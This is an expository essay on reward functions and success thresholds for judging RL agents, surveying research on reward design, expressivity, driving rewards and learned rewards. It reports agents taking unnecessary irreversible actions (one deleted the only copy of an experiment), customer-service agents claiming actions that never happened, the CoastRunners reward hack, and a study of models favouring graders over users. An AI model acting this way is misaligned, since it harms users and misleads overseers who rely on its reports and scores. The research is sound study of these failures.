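A user may not care about a mistake that the agent later repairs, but lasting damage matters. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The episode still counted as solved. Rahman and colleagues used a language model as a judge and found 65 unsafe actions across all the episodes. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Between 3 and 14 of the solved episodes included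 an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models did the judging. Such episodes are rare, at most about 1% of those solved, but raising the success threshold can't filter them out because their return is 1, the same as every other success.

Keeping the whole trajectory preserves this information, but somebody has to read it. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on finding the first mistake in failed episodes. The best result was 26.8% on software repair and 32.3% on terminal tasks. A much smaller model trained on annotators' labels located mistakes better. Using it to choose among several attempts by the same agent raised success on one terminal test from 81.8% to 90.2%.

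Hidden problems are far more common in tests of customer service, where the agent has to follow company rules as well as get the right result. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had three models handle airline and retail requests, with four attempts at each task. A language model then checked the transcripts against six requirements, such as obeying the company's policy, describing it correctly and not claiming actions that never happened. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the successes broke at least one requirement. Counting only the successes that broke none also changed the ranking. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 led Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% when all successes counted, but trailed it by 16% to 27% under the stricter count.

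Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the high rates. But the check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, and the judge was GPT-5, which was also the agent with the cleanest record.

Violations also vary in seriousness, which a perfect score does not show. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 episodes (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, earned a perfect score. Many of these violations were minor. Across all of the model's episodes, successful or not, 449 of 723 violations consisted of writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. Others were more worrying, such as doing sums without the required calculator.

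Information missing from the score can also distort training. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 7-billion-parameter language model to question a simulated patient and then choose a diagnosis, rewarding only the final answer. The reward rose during training, but the number of new medical facts the model obtained per question did not.

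Zou and colleagues replaced every patient answer with "Unknown" to test how much the answers mattered. This lowered the model's accuracy from 41.25% to 30.50% before training, but only from 61.00% to 55.50% after training. Training therefore raised accuracy by about 20 points with the answers and 25 points without them. The model had become much better at guessing from the opening description and less dependent on the interview that the task was meant to teach. It would have met a 55% accuracy threshold with or without the patient's answers, so meeting that threshold would not have shown how little it relied on them.

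Zou and colleagues then gave the model simple feedback on individual steps, such as whether a question had produced new information, and left the final reward unchanged. On a task that involved working out a user's preferences, this raised the average score from 18.3 to 80.3. The improvement was much smaller on their other tasks, but in nearly every case the feedback helped the model learn something it had not learned from the final result.

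### Would a better reward function count everything?

A reward function that gives points for everything that matters would partly solve these problems. If the surveillance drone received a single penalty of 100 points for crashing, no crashed flight could reach 30, because all six targets together earn only 60. A threshold of 30 would then guarantee at least three targets and no crash. A huge penalty works well for any outcome the user would never accept, whatever else the agent achieved.

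A threshold on the return works less well when users want at least a certain amount of something. Suppose the designer replaces the faulty battery term with 0.1 points for each percent of charge left at the end. Visiting three targets with 40% of the battery left now earns 34 points, so a supervisor who wants at least that much sets the threshold at 34. But visiting four targets and ending with an empty battery earns 40, which also passes. Raising the battery's weight to 1 point per percent creates a different problem. The desired flight now earns 70, but so does a drone that visits no targets and lands with 70% of its charge.

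Adding terms can't solve this, because the return still gives only one equation:

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_k = G$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the totals for the separate terms and $G$ is the return. With two terms, the combinations that give a particular return lie on a line, and with three they lie on a plane. Every new term brings another total to work out, but no new equation. The reward function may now respond to everything the user cares about, which should improve what the agent learns. The user is still in no position to work out from the total what happened in an episode. (Whether a reward function can express everything a user wants in the first place is a separate question.)

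The designer could give the terms weights so different in size that each occupies its own decimal places, as targets and ground steps do in the drone's original reward. But each term would then outweigh all the smaller ones combined. The original penalty for time on the ground is easy to read off a single return because it is too small to offset a target. Few users would want to rank all their concerns so strictly, and the method doesn't work for averages anyway.

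Another option is to multiply the terms or cap the total instead of adding them. Cao and colleagues multiply the success score by six checks, each worth 1 or 0, so one violation reduces the whole score to 0. Sharma and colleagues cap the overall score at the lowest score on any critical check, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for a low one. A passing score then guarantees that the agent met every listed requirement, which a sum can't generally do.

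But a score of 0 doesn't show which requirement the agent failed. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their version penalizes a trivial slip as much as a serious one. Both methods combine a separate result for each requirement, so the designer already has a list that the user could read directly.

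## Can one reward number express what a user wants?

A return that hides the details of an episode could still rank episodes correctly, which would be enough for many purposes. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that a suitable reward always exists. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. As Murphy remarks, whether this is true depends on what we mean by goals and purposes.

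### The case for a single number

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the bolder claim in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximizing reward can account for intelligence and all its abilities. They argue that maximizing even a simple reward in a rich environment requires many skills. An agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects may have to learn to recognize pebbles, understand tides and persuade people to help. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes two more of Silver and colleagues' arguments. The first is that a single number can represent a weighted mix of objectives, trade-offs over time, and risk-seeking or risk-averse preferences. The second is that a method that maximizes any cumulative reward also handles the special cases, while a method built for one special case may not transfer to others.

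The pebble argument is about what an agent would learn. A supervisor setting a threshold needs to know whether the points match anybody's wishes, and the argument doesn't show that they do.

### Five conditions on what the user prefers

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) formalized Sutton's claim in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles such as a 60% chance of one history and a 40% chance of another. A reward function expresses the goal if the expected sum of rewards ranks policies in the same order as the preferences do. They prove that such a reward function exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under risk.

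Completeness requires the user to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that some things have no common measure, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. If a person were indifferent between the two, adding a free coffee to the breakfast would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. The doughnut truck's supervisor may likewise have no view on how many late deliveries are as bad as one frightened pedestrian. A reward function that covers both will imply an answer anyway. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't want to abandon reward for this reason, but they want designers to know what they give up by using it.

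Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. Suppose a dispatcher picks the safer of two roads if their travel times differ by five minutes or less, and the faster one otherwise. Three roads take 20, 24 and 28 minutes, and each slower road is safer. The dispatcher then prefers the 24-minute road to the 20-minute one, the 28-minute road to the 24-minute one, and the 20-minute road to the 28-minute one, so no assignment of one number to each road can match these preferences.

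Independence means that a preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. A minimum chance of success can break this condition. The bakery, for example, wants the highest average return among trucks with at least a 95% chance of meeting the threshold, so it prefers the cautious truck to the fast one, which succeeds too rarely. Now suppose a coin toss replaces each truck with the cautious one half the time. The cautious truck's prospects stay the same, but the fast truck becomes the mixture described earlier, which just meets the 95% minimum and has the higher average, so the bakery's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give a similar reversal for an agent that has to keep a second total above a limit.

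Suppose a user prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to a delivery that injures somebody. Continuity requires some probability of injury at which the user finds the slow delivery exactly as good as a gamble between the fast delivery and the injury. Someone who refuses the gamble however small the probability of injury violates this condition. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) represent such preferences with an ordered list of rewards, in which the second reward matters only when the first is tied.

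A large penalty doesn't have the same effect, because it lowers the crash risk a planner will accept but never to zero. With the 100-point crash penalty considered earlier for the surveillance drone, a planner that earns 10 points per target would accept a crash risk of almost 10% to reach one more. Perhaps few users want zero risk, though, since anyone who sends a truck onto a public road accepts some chance of an injury.

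The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, applies when the same step is added to the start of two histories. The preference between them may stay as strong or weaken by a factor that depends only on that step, but it may not reverse. A person who normally prefers curry to pizza for dinner, but prefers pizza after a curry lunch, breaks this condition.

Preferences that meet all five conditions have a value $u$ for every history that obeys

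$$u(\text{step, then } h) = r(\text{step}) + \gamma(\text{step})\cdot u(h)$$

Here $h$ is the rest of the history, $r$ is the reward for the first step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can differ between steps. The preferences determine $r$ except for its scale. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

The first four conditions are enough to give every complete history a number. The reward for a step is then the change in that number when the step occurs, but calculating it may require the whole record up to that point. The fifth condition makes possible a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Most training methods rely on a Markov reward, but an evaluator with a full flight log doesn't need one.

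Psychologists have long known that people's choices violate the theory of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from their behaviour in pursuing it. That is a good answer for the three roads, because the dispatcher would probably want to correct the circular preferences once somebody pointed them out. It is less convincing for the bakery, which set its 95% minimum on purpose and may see no reason to drop it.

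### A task that no reward on states and actions can express

The fifth condition fails for some ordinary tasks. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) let a user describe a task by listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking trajectories. For each of these methods, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One such task requires an agent on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward function can place the four policies that do this above all the others.

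Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and it fits the delivery truck well. Suppose the truck drives out and back each day and can take the north or the south road each way. To avoid an ambush, the dispatcher wants it to return by a different road. The state records only whether the truck is on its way out or back. Let $n_1$ and $s_1$ be the rewards for taking the north and south roads on the way out, and $n_2$ and $s_2$ the rewards on the way back. The two acceptable policies return $n_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 + n_2$, and the two unacceptable ones return $n_1 + n_2$ and $s_1 + s_2$. But

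$$(n_1 + s_2) + (s_1 + n_2) = (n_1 + n_2) + (s_1 + s_2)$$

Whatever rewards the designer picks, the scores of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the scores of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, so no threshold separates the two groups.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth condition, which the task violates because the better road home depends on the road out. The designer can fix this by adding the outward road to the state and giving one point for returning by the other road. This approach lets the reward hypothesis hold for many tasks, but the designer has to know in advance what the state should record, and the agent has more states to learn about.

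Keeping two totals also works. The truck earns one point in the first total for each trip on the north road and one in the second for each trip on the south road, and the dispatcher requires at least one point in each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can always characterize a chosen set of deterministic policies, which never choose at random.

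Abel and colleagues also measured how common the problem is in small random environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may be unlike anything a user would ask for, so these figures don't indicate how often real tasks lack a suitable reward.

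They also give an algorithm that takes a task and a complete model of a finite environment, and either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Given a list of acceptable policies, the algorithm writes an inequality for each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, then looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities. The answer holds only for the environments in the model. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a reward that suits the bakery's current road map may not suit a new one.

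One advantage of a threshold is that the acceptable policies don't need equal returns. If the dispatcher only wants the truck to use the north road at least once, a reward of one point per trip on that road gives the four policies returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0. A threshold of 1 then accepts the three policies that use the road and rejects the fourth. As the equation above shows, any reward that gave those three equal returns would give the fourth the same return.

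### When a user wants several things

Vamplew and colleagues argue that most real tasks have several conflicting objectives, and that combining them in a weighted sum excludes some reasonable compromises. Suppose a survey drone can photograph ten farms in the northern district, ten in the southern district, or four in each. If the weights for the two districts sum to 1, the better one-sided flight always scores at least 5, while the balanced flight scores 4. No choice of weights favours the balanced flight, although a user who needs pictures of both districts would choose it. Alternating between the one-sided flights averages five farms per district, but each flight still misses one district.

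Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if a user ranks policies by their average returns on several rewards, a single Markov reward on the same states and actions can reproduce the ranking only if it matches a ranking by a weighted sum of those returns. Except in trivial cases, this rules out ranking policies by their lowest average return, by how many minimum averages they meet, or by one objective with another as a tie-breaker. They also show that Markov rewards can't express the usual forms of risk aversion. For example, a user may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. The value of another point to this user depends on how many points the agent already has, which can't be determined from the current step alone.

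A single reward can still express this goal if the designer again enlarges the state, this time to include both farm counts. The designer can then set the reward at the end of the flight to the smaller count, so that the three flights score 0, 0 and 4. But a weighted sum of simple rewards, each based on the current step, cannot express every goal.

Vamplew and colleagues also consider the reply that an agent maximizing one reward might develop several internal objectives by itself, much as evolution produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. They answer that designers who can write down the separate objectives should do so, since this is easier than finding one number that captures them all. Separate rewards also let an agent learn policies for several possible priorities, so it can switch quickly when the user's priorities change. This practical argument seems the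 stronger part of their case, because even if a perfect single reward exists, designers still have to find it.

### Finding the best behaviour and grading the rest

Rewards are easy to design if the only aim is to make one chosen policy the best. For any deterministic policy that needs no memory, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives the agent +1 whenever it does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. For a task that ends, rewards of 0 and −1 are safer, because with +1 per step the agent could collect more reward by delaying the end.

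The resulting return is useless for judging deliveries. With the threshold at 0, a truck that follows the prescribed policy and loses its load to the gang passes with a score of 0, while a truck that makes one unprescribed turn and still delivers fails with a score of −1.

Ordinary rewards can have the same fault in a less obvious form. Suppose two designers write reward functions for the delivery truck, and three kinds of episode receive these returns:

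| Episode | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers on time | 10 | 10 |
| Delivers late | 6 | 1 |
| Turns back with the load intact | 0 | 5 |

Both rewards are highest for delivering on time, so ideal training would produce the same behaviour with either. But a threshold of 4 passes a late delivery under reward A and fails it under reward B, and the reverse is true for a truck that turns back. No threshold works for a user of reward B who would accept a late delivery but not a returned load, because any threshold low enough to pass the late delivery, which scores 1, also passes the returned load, which scores 5.

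The two rewards rank late delivery and turning back in opposite orders. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that such a disagreement doesn't by itself show whether an agent trained on the wrong reward will do good or harm. Here the disagreement would do no harm if training always found the best behaviour. Skalse and Abate note that training often can't do this in complex tasks, so they think a reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly. Designers therefore have some reason to care about the lower rows of the table even if nobody sets a threshold.

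Even a reward that ranks policies correctly can misjudge single episodes. Suppose reward A also adds 5 points on dry days and subtracts 5 on wet ones, and the two are equally common. If the weather doesn't affect the driving, every policy's average stays the same. But a late delivery now scores 11 on a dry day and 1 on a wet one, so it passes a threshold of 4 only on dry days.

The spacing between the rewards matters too. A reward that gave the three episodes 10, 9 and 0 would rank them as reward A does, and the same two would pass a threshold of 4. A truck that delivers late on half its runs and turns back on the other half would pass half the time under either reward. But its outcome assessment is −0.33 under reward A and 0.11 with the new spacing, so the supervisor would see negative confidence in one case and positive in the other.

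A ranking is not enough to decide between a reward of 6 and a reward of 9 for late delivery. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for. In Bowling and colleagues' theory, those include preferences about gambles. A reward of 6 means that the user finds late delivery exactly as good as a 60% chance of an on-time delivery and a 40% chance of a returned load, and a reward of 9 raises the 60% to 90%. A designer could ask the user about this directly but may never need to, because training will often produce a good truck without the answer.

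In outcome assessment, the reward determines which outcomes count as better and by how much. Israelsen and colleagues have not yet worked out in detail how to compute the part of their framework that covers agreement with the user's intent, so the supervisor has to find another way to check whether the reward's scores for imperfect deliveries match the bakery's own judgment.

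## Do the reward functions in use agree with their users?

Some reward functions match their purpose almost exactly. A chess program can earn 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the designer doesn't have to guess what counts as winning because the rules of chess define it. A threshold of 1 accepts only wins, while a player who needs only a draw can set it at 0. An average return of 0.6 over many games without draws means the program won 80% of them. Money can work the same way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers often state rewards in currency when profit or lower cost is the explicit goal, as in stock trading and tax collection.

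A reward function agrees with its users only for a particular purpose. A chess program meant to give a child an enjoyable game needs a different reward from one meant to win. Driving a car or delivering doughnuts has no official score, so a designer has to invent one.

### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

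This is the best-known example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. OpenAI had assumed that the score reflected the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents.

The circling boat would have passed a success threshold set at the average human score. A stricter threshold would have been worse, because the boat scored more than any boat can by completing the course in the normal way. If the threshold were high enough for the circling boat to fail, every boat that finishes the race normally would fail too, and if it were slightly lower, it could be that only circling boats would pass.

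DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as reward shaping. The targets were there to guide the agent towards the finish, but they changed which behaviour scored best. Shaping can avoid this if it takes a form called potential-based:

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ is a number the designer gives to each state, such as progress along the course. The boat gains points as it advances and loses them when it turns back, so a full circle earns nothing if rewards are not discounted.

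Even safe shaping can require a different success threshold. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that it changes the average return of every behaviour by the same amount, provided that all the behaviours have the same starting conditions. Their ranking therefore stays the same. Suppose the designer of the doughnut truck sets $\Phi$ at −50 for each junction left to the destination, and at 0 once an episode ends. From a start six junctions away, every undiscounted return rises by 300, so a threshold of 0 has to become 300. From a start two junctions away, the threshold has to become 100.

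OpenAI adds that imperfect measures often work well. The boat is one example, so finding out how often such measures fail takes a survey of many reward functions.

### How many crashes a driving reward allows

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in depth. These ten date from 2017 to 2020. Only one described its task completely, so the reviewers had to write to the other papers' authors for the missing details.

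Their simplest test compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anybody would rather have the parked car, but of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where safety matters less.)

The reward in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives the car one point per metre of progress, and Knox and colleagues estimate that a total wreck subtracts only 0.00002 points. On a one-kilometre route, a crash at the halfway point returns 501, staying parked returns 0 and arriving safely returns 1003. A success threshold of 1000 accepts only the safe arrival on this route, but on a two-kilometre route it also accepts a crash at the halfway point, which returns about 1001.

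The other two reward functions rank the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues looked at how much risk each one tolerates. They calculated the probability of arrival, $p$, at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1 - p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

A car that arrives more often than this scores better by driving than by staying at home. At the break-even point, the car makes $p/(1-p)$ safe trips per crash and crashes halfway through a trip, so it covers $p/(1-p) + 0.5$ route lengths per crash.

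LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving among pedestrians, uses the stricter of the two rewards. The car loses 0.1 points for every tenth of a second and 0.1 for each step on which it changes speed. A collision subtracts $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$ points, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. The route is about 40 metres long, and the system's average trip takes 29.6 seconds with 18.2 changes of speed. A safe arrival therefore returns −29.6 − 1.82 = −31.42, while staying parked until the two-minute time limit returns −120.

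For the crash, the car loses half of 31.42 on the way and about 2,326 in the collision, which happens at the average speed of 1.35 metres per second. The return is −2,341.86. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which omits the speed term, but their final result agrees with the larger figure.) The break-even probability is then

$$p = \frac{-120 + 2341.86}{-31.42 + 2341.86} \approx 0.9617$$

That is about 25 safe trips per crash, or one crash every 1.02 kilometres.

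| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1003 | None, since even a certain crash beats parking |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,341.86 | −120 | −31.42 | 1.02 km |

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with American accident figures. By their rough estimate, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager would break even. The collision penalty would have to rise from about 2,300 points to roughly 4.5 million for the break-even crash rate to match the teenager's.

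The comparison is loose, because the human figures count collisions reported to the police, while a LeTS-Drive collision can be a bump at walking pace. But unreported bumps would have to be very common to explain a factor of 2,000. The result also depends on settings unrelated to safety. If the time limit were four minutes instead of two, a car that stayed parked would lose 240 points, and the break-even distance would fall to about 0.42 kilometres.

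These rewards would badly mislead a supervisor who relied on outcome assessment. If the threshold is the return for staying parked, a car that crashes at the break-even rate scores 0, and any safer car scores above 0. A LeTS-Drive car that crashed once every two kilometres would score about 0.33, which indicates moderate confidence in a car that is too dangerous for the road.

In defence of these designers, a safe arrival still scores highest under the rewards in the table, so an agent that learns to drive perfectly gains nothing by crashing. A severe crash penalty can also teach an agent that has just started learning never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves, or begin with an agent that already drives fairly well. Their reply seems right for judging agents, whether or not it is right for training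 them, because a success threshold is most useful for imperfect agents, which these rewards misjudge.

Sometimes a success threshold can distinguish a better agent from a worse one when their average rewards are equal. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the share of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer to be passengers in the second car. If success means completing the full route, the second car succeeds on half its trips and the first never does.

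### Why experts write faulty rewards

All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and trained again. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, such as points for overtaking or penalties for leaving the centre of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes can make a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian.

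Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, examined how trial-and-error design affects reward functions. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Their experiments used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

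Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they changed one training setting, ranked the functions again, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. So the reward functions that worked well before a change were hardly more likely than others to work well after it.

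Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. With one reward function, the DDQN algorithm kept its agent fed for 232,055 steps over 5,000 training episodes, or about 46 steps per episode. With the same reward function, A2C kept its agent fed for 107 steps in total. These totals include the learning period, so a reward function can describe the task correctly and still score badly because it is hard to learn from.

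In the second part of the work, Booth and colleagues tested whether experts describe the task correctly. They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a cash bonus for the best agents. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 were correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were also correct when they were in opposite corners. For the other 16 rewards (53%), the best policy was not the one the expert wanted in at least one of the two layouts.

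One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was the best state and being hungry and thirsty was the worst, and gave them 1 and −1 points per step. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being fed but thirsty got −0.35. Each number looks sensible by itself, but the policy that earns the most reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent can earn up to 60 points this way without eating once. If it goes to the food, it can earn more per step for a while, but it soon gets thirsty and then loses a point for every step it is hungry on the walk back to the water.

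Most of the experts (83%) chose reward values by asking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate, although the agent maximizes their sum. So when someone sets a success threshold on the return, the designer of the reward function may never have thought about what that total would mean.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts "overfit" their rewards, meaning they had tried another reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That figure deserves less weight because the required margin was 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, only four per episode, and the test replaced the algorithm settings the experts had chosen. Some differences were much larger, though. One participant abandoned a reward that kept a DDQN agent fed for 138,092 steps in favour of one that kept it fed for 1,031.

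The experts could have avoided these errors by giving one point for each fed step. That reward matches the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to aid training. A success threshold belongs on the first definition. Their evidence comes from one small grid, but experts who make such errors there are unlikely to find larger tasks easier.

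### Rewards learned from people's choices

A designer can also avoid choosing the numbers. People compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network learns a reward that explains their choices. The usual method assumes that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 depends on their total rewards, $G_1$ and $G_2$:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_2}}$$

Under this formula, when one clip is worth one point more than another, people choose it about 73% of the time. The agent trains on the learned reward while people compare its latest clips, and the agent and the learned reward improve together.

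Researchers used to judge a learned reward function by how well the agent trained alongside it performed. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, freezing the learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. They replaced human choices with computer-generated ones based on a known true reward, so they could measure how well each agent did by that reward.

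McKinney and colleagues varied how much the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For each amount, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. Increasing the original agent's training from 1 million steps to as many as 8 million made it better but made the new agents worse. They suggest that a well-trained agent produces almost only good clips, so the reward network is trained on few examples of the bad or middling behaviour that every new agent starts with.

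In a simpler task, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms joined by a doorway. The original agents seldom visited the other room, so the network had little data on it and sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. Some new agents then earned almost none of the true reward. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced these accidental rewards, and every new agent did at least as well as the original.

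A supervisor could easily be fooled, because a new agent in the wrong room may have an excellent return under the learned reward, even if the original agent succeeded. However, McKinney and colleagues used simple tasks, and the harmful effect of extra practice did not appear in their small grid worlds. Their results show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

### Comparing two rankings

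If a reward's origin says little about its quality, somebody has to test it against what people want. In 2025 Muslimani and colleagues proposed a direct measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks some episodes, or some mixtures of episodes, from best to worst. The reward function ranks them too, by average return. TAC is the version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

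$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate TAC with a car whose return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They also consider a risky car that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes one time in ten, for an average return of 4. The reward ranks the risky car above the parked one, but most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

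The coefficient treats all disagreements alike. The one pair that the reward function misorders here matters most for safety, but a reward function that misordered two equally harmless trips could also score 0.67. A user should therefore look at which pairs are misordered, as well as how many.

A perfect TAC doesn't determine the right threshold either. The two delivery-truck rewards, which differed only in whether a late delivery earned 6 or 9 points, can both have a TAC of 1, although they led to opposite verdicts on the same truck. Ranking mixtures of outcomes helps distinguish them. A truck that arrives on time three times in four and otherwise turns back averages 7.5 points under both rewards, so if the bakery says whether it prefers that truck or a late delivery, its answer will contradict one of the two.

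Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient (TAC) with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. The participants chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw TAC, and 95% when they saw TAC and a chart of the rankings. Their reported mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 with the reward functions alone to 1.96 with TAC and 1.83 with TAC and the chart.

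The test favoured TAC because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, which also decided which reward was better. TAC therefore gave participants a strong hint about the right answer. The study also did not count the time a real expert would need to rank the episodes, but the ranking might not take long, since 12 well-chosen episodes gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200.

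In a follow-up (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues gave 11 practitioners with advanced degrees the harder task of choosing all eight weights in the reward for *Lunar Lander*. A human expert had watched pairs of landings and picked the better one in each. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to both landings in a pair, and six could also see the TAC. Agents trained on the final rewards touched the landing pad in 63% of attempts in the group with TAC and 20% in the group without it. Workload was 30% lower with TAC.

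These averages are uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. The standard error for the group without TAC was also 20 percentage points. If that figure describes the spread between participants, one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four rewards almost never. So a typical practitioner without TAC wrote a reward that failed, even though they could check every pair by eye.

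Even with TAC, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore built Soft-TAC, which trains a network to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient. Soft-TAC matched or beat the usual way of learning from comparisons on three standard tasks, and it produced more distinct driving styles in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*. They prove that if people's choices contain no errors, and in the limit where the smooth version becomes the exact one, the rewards that maximize it are precisely those that agree with every choice, if any such reward exists. The guarantee covers only the pairs that people compared, so a new agent could still behave in ways it doesn't cover.

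### Language models and their graders

When an automated grader scores a language model's answers during training, agreement between grader and user is only part of the problem, because a capable model can act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by changing those beliefs.

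Researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If each copy writes in the style that graders reward in its documents, the model is putting the graders' preference ahead of the users'. The documents must include the users' preference because a model trained only on what graders reward might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

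To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please graders, users or the developer's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

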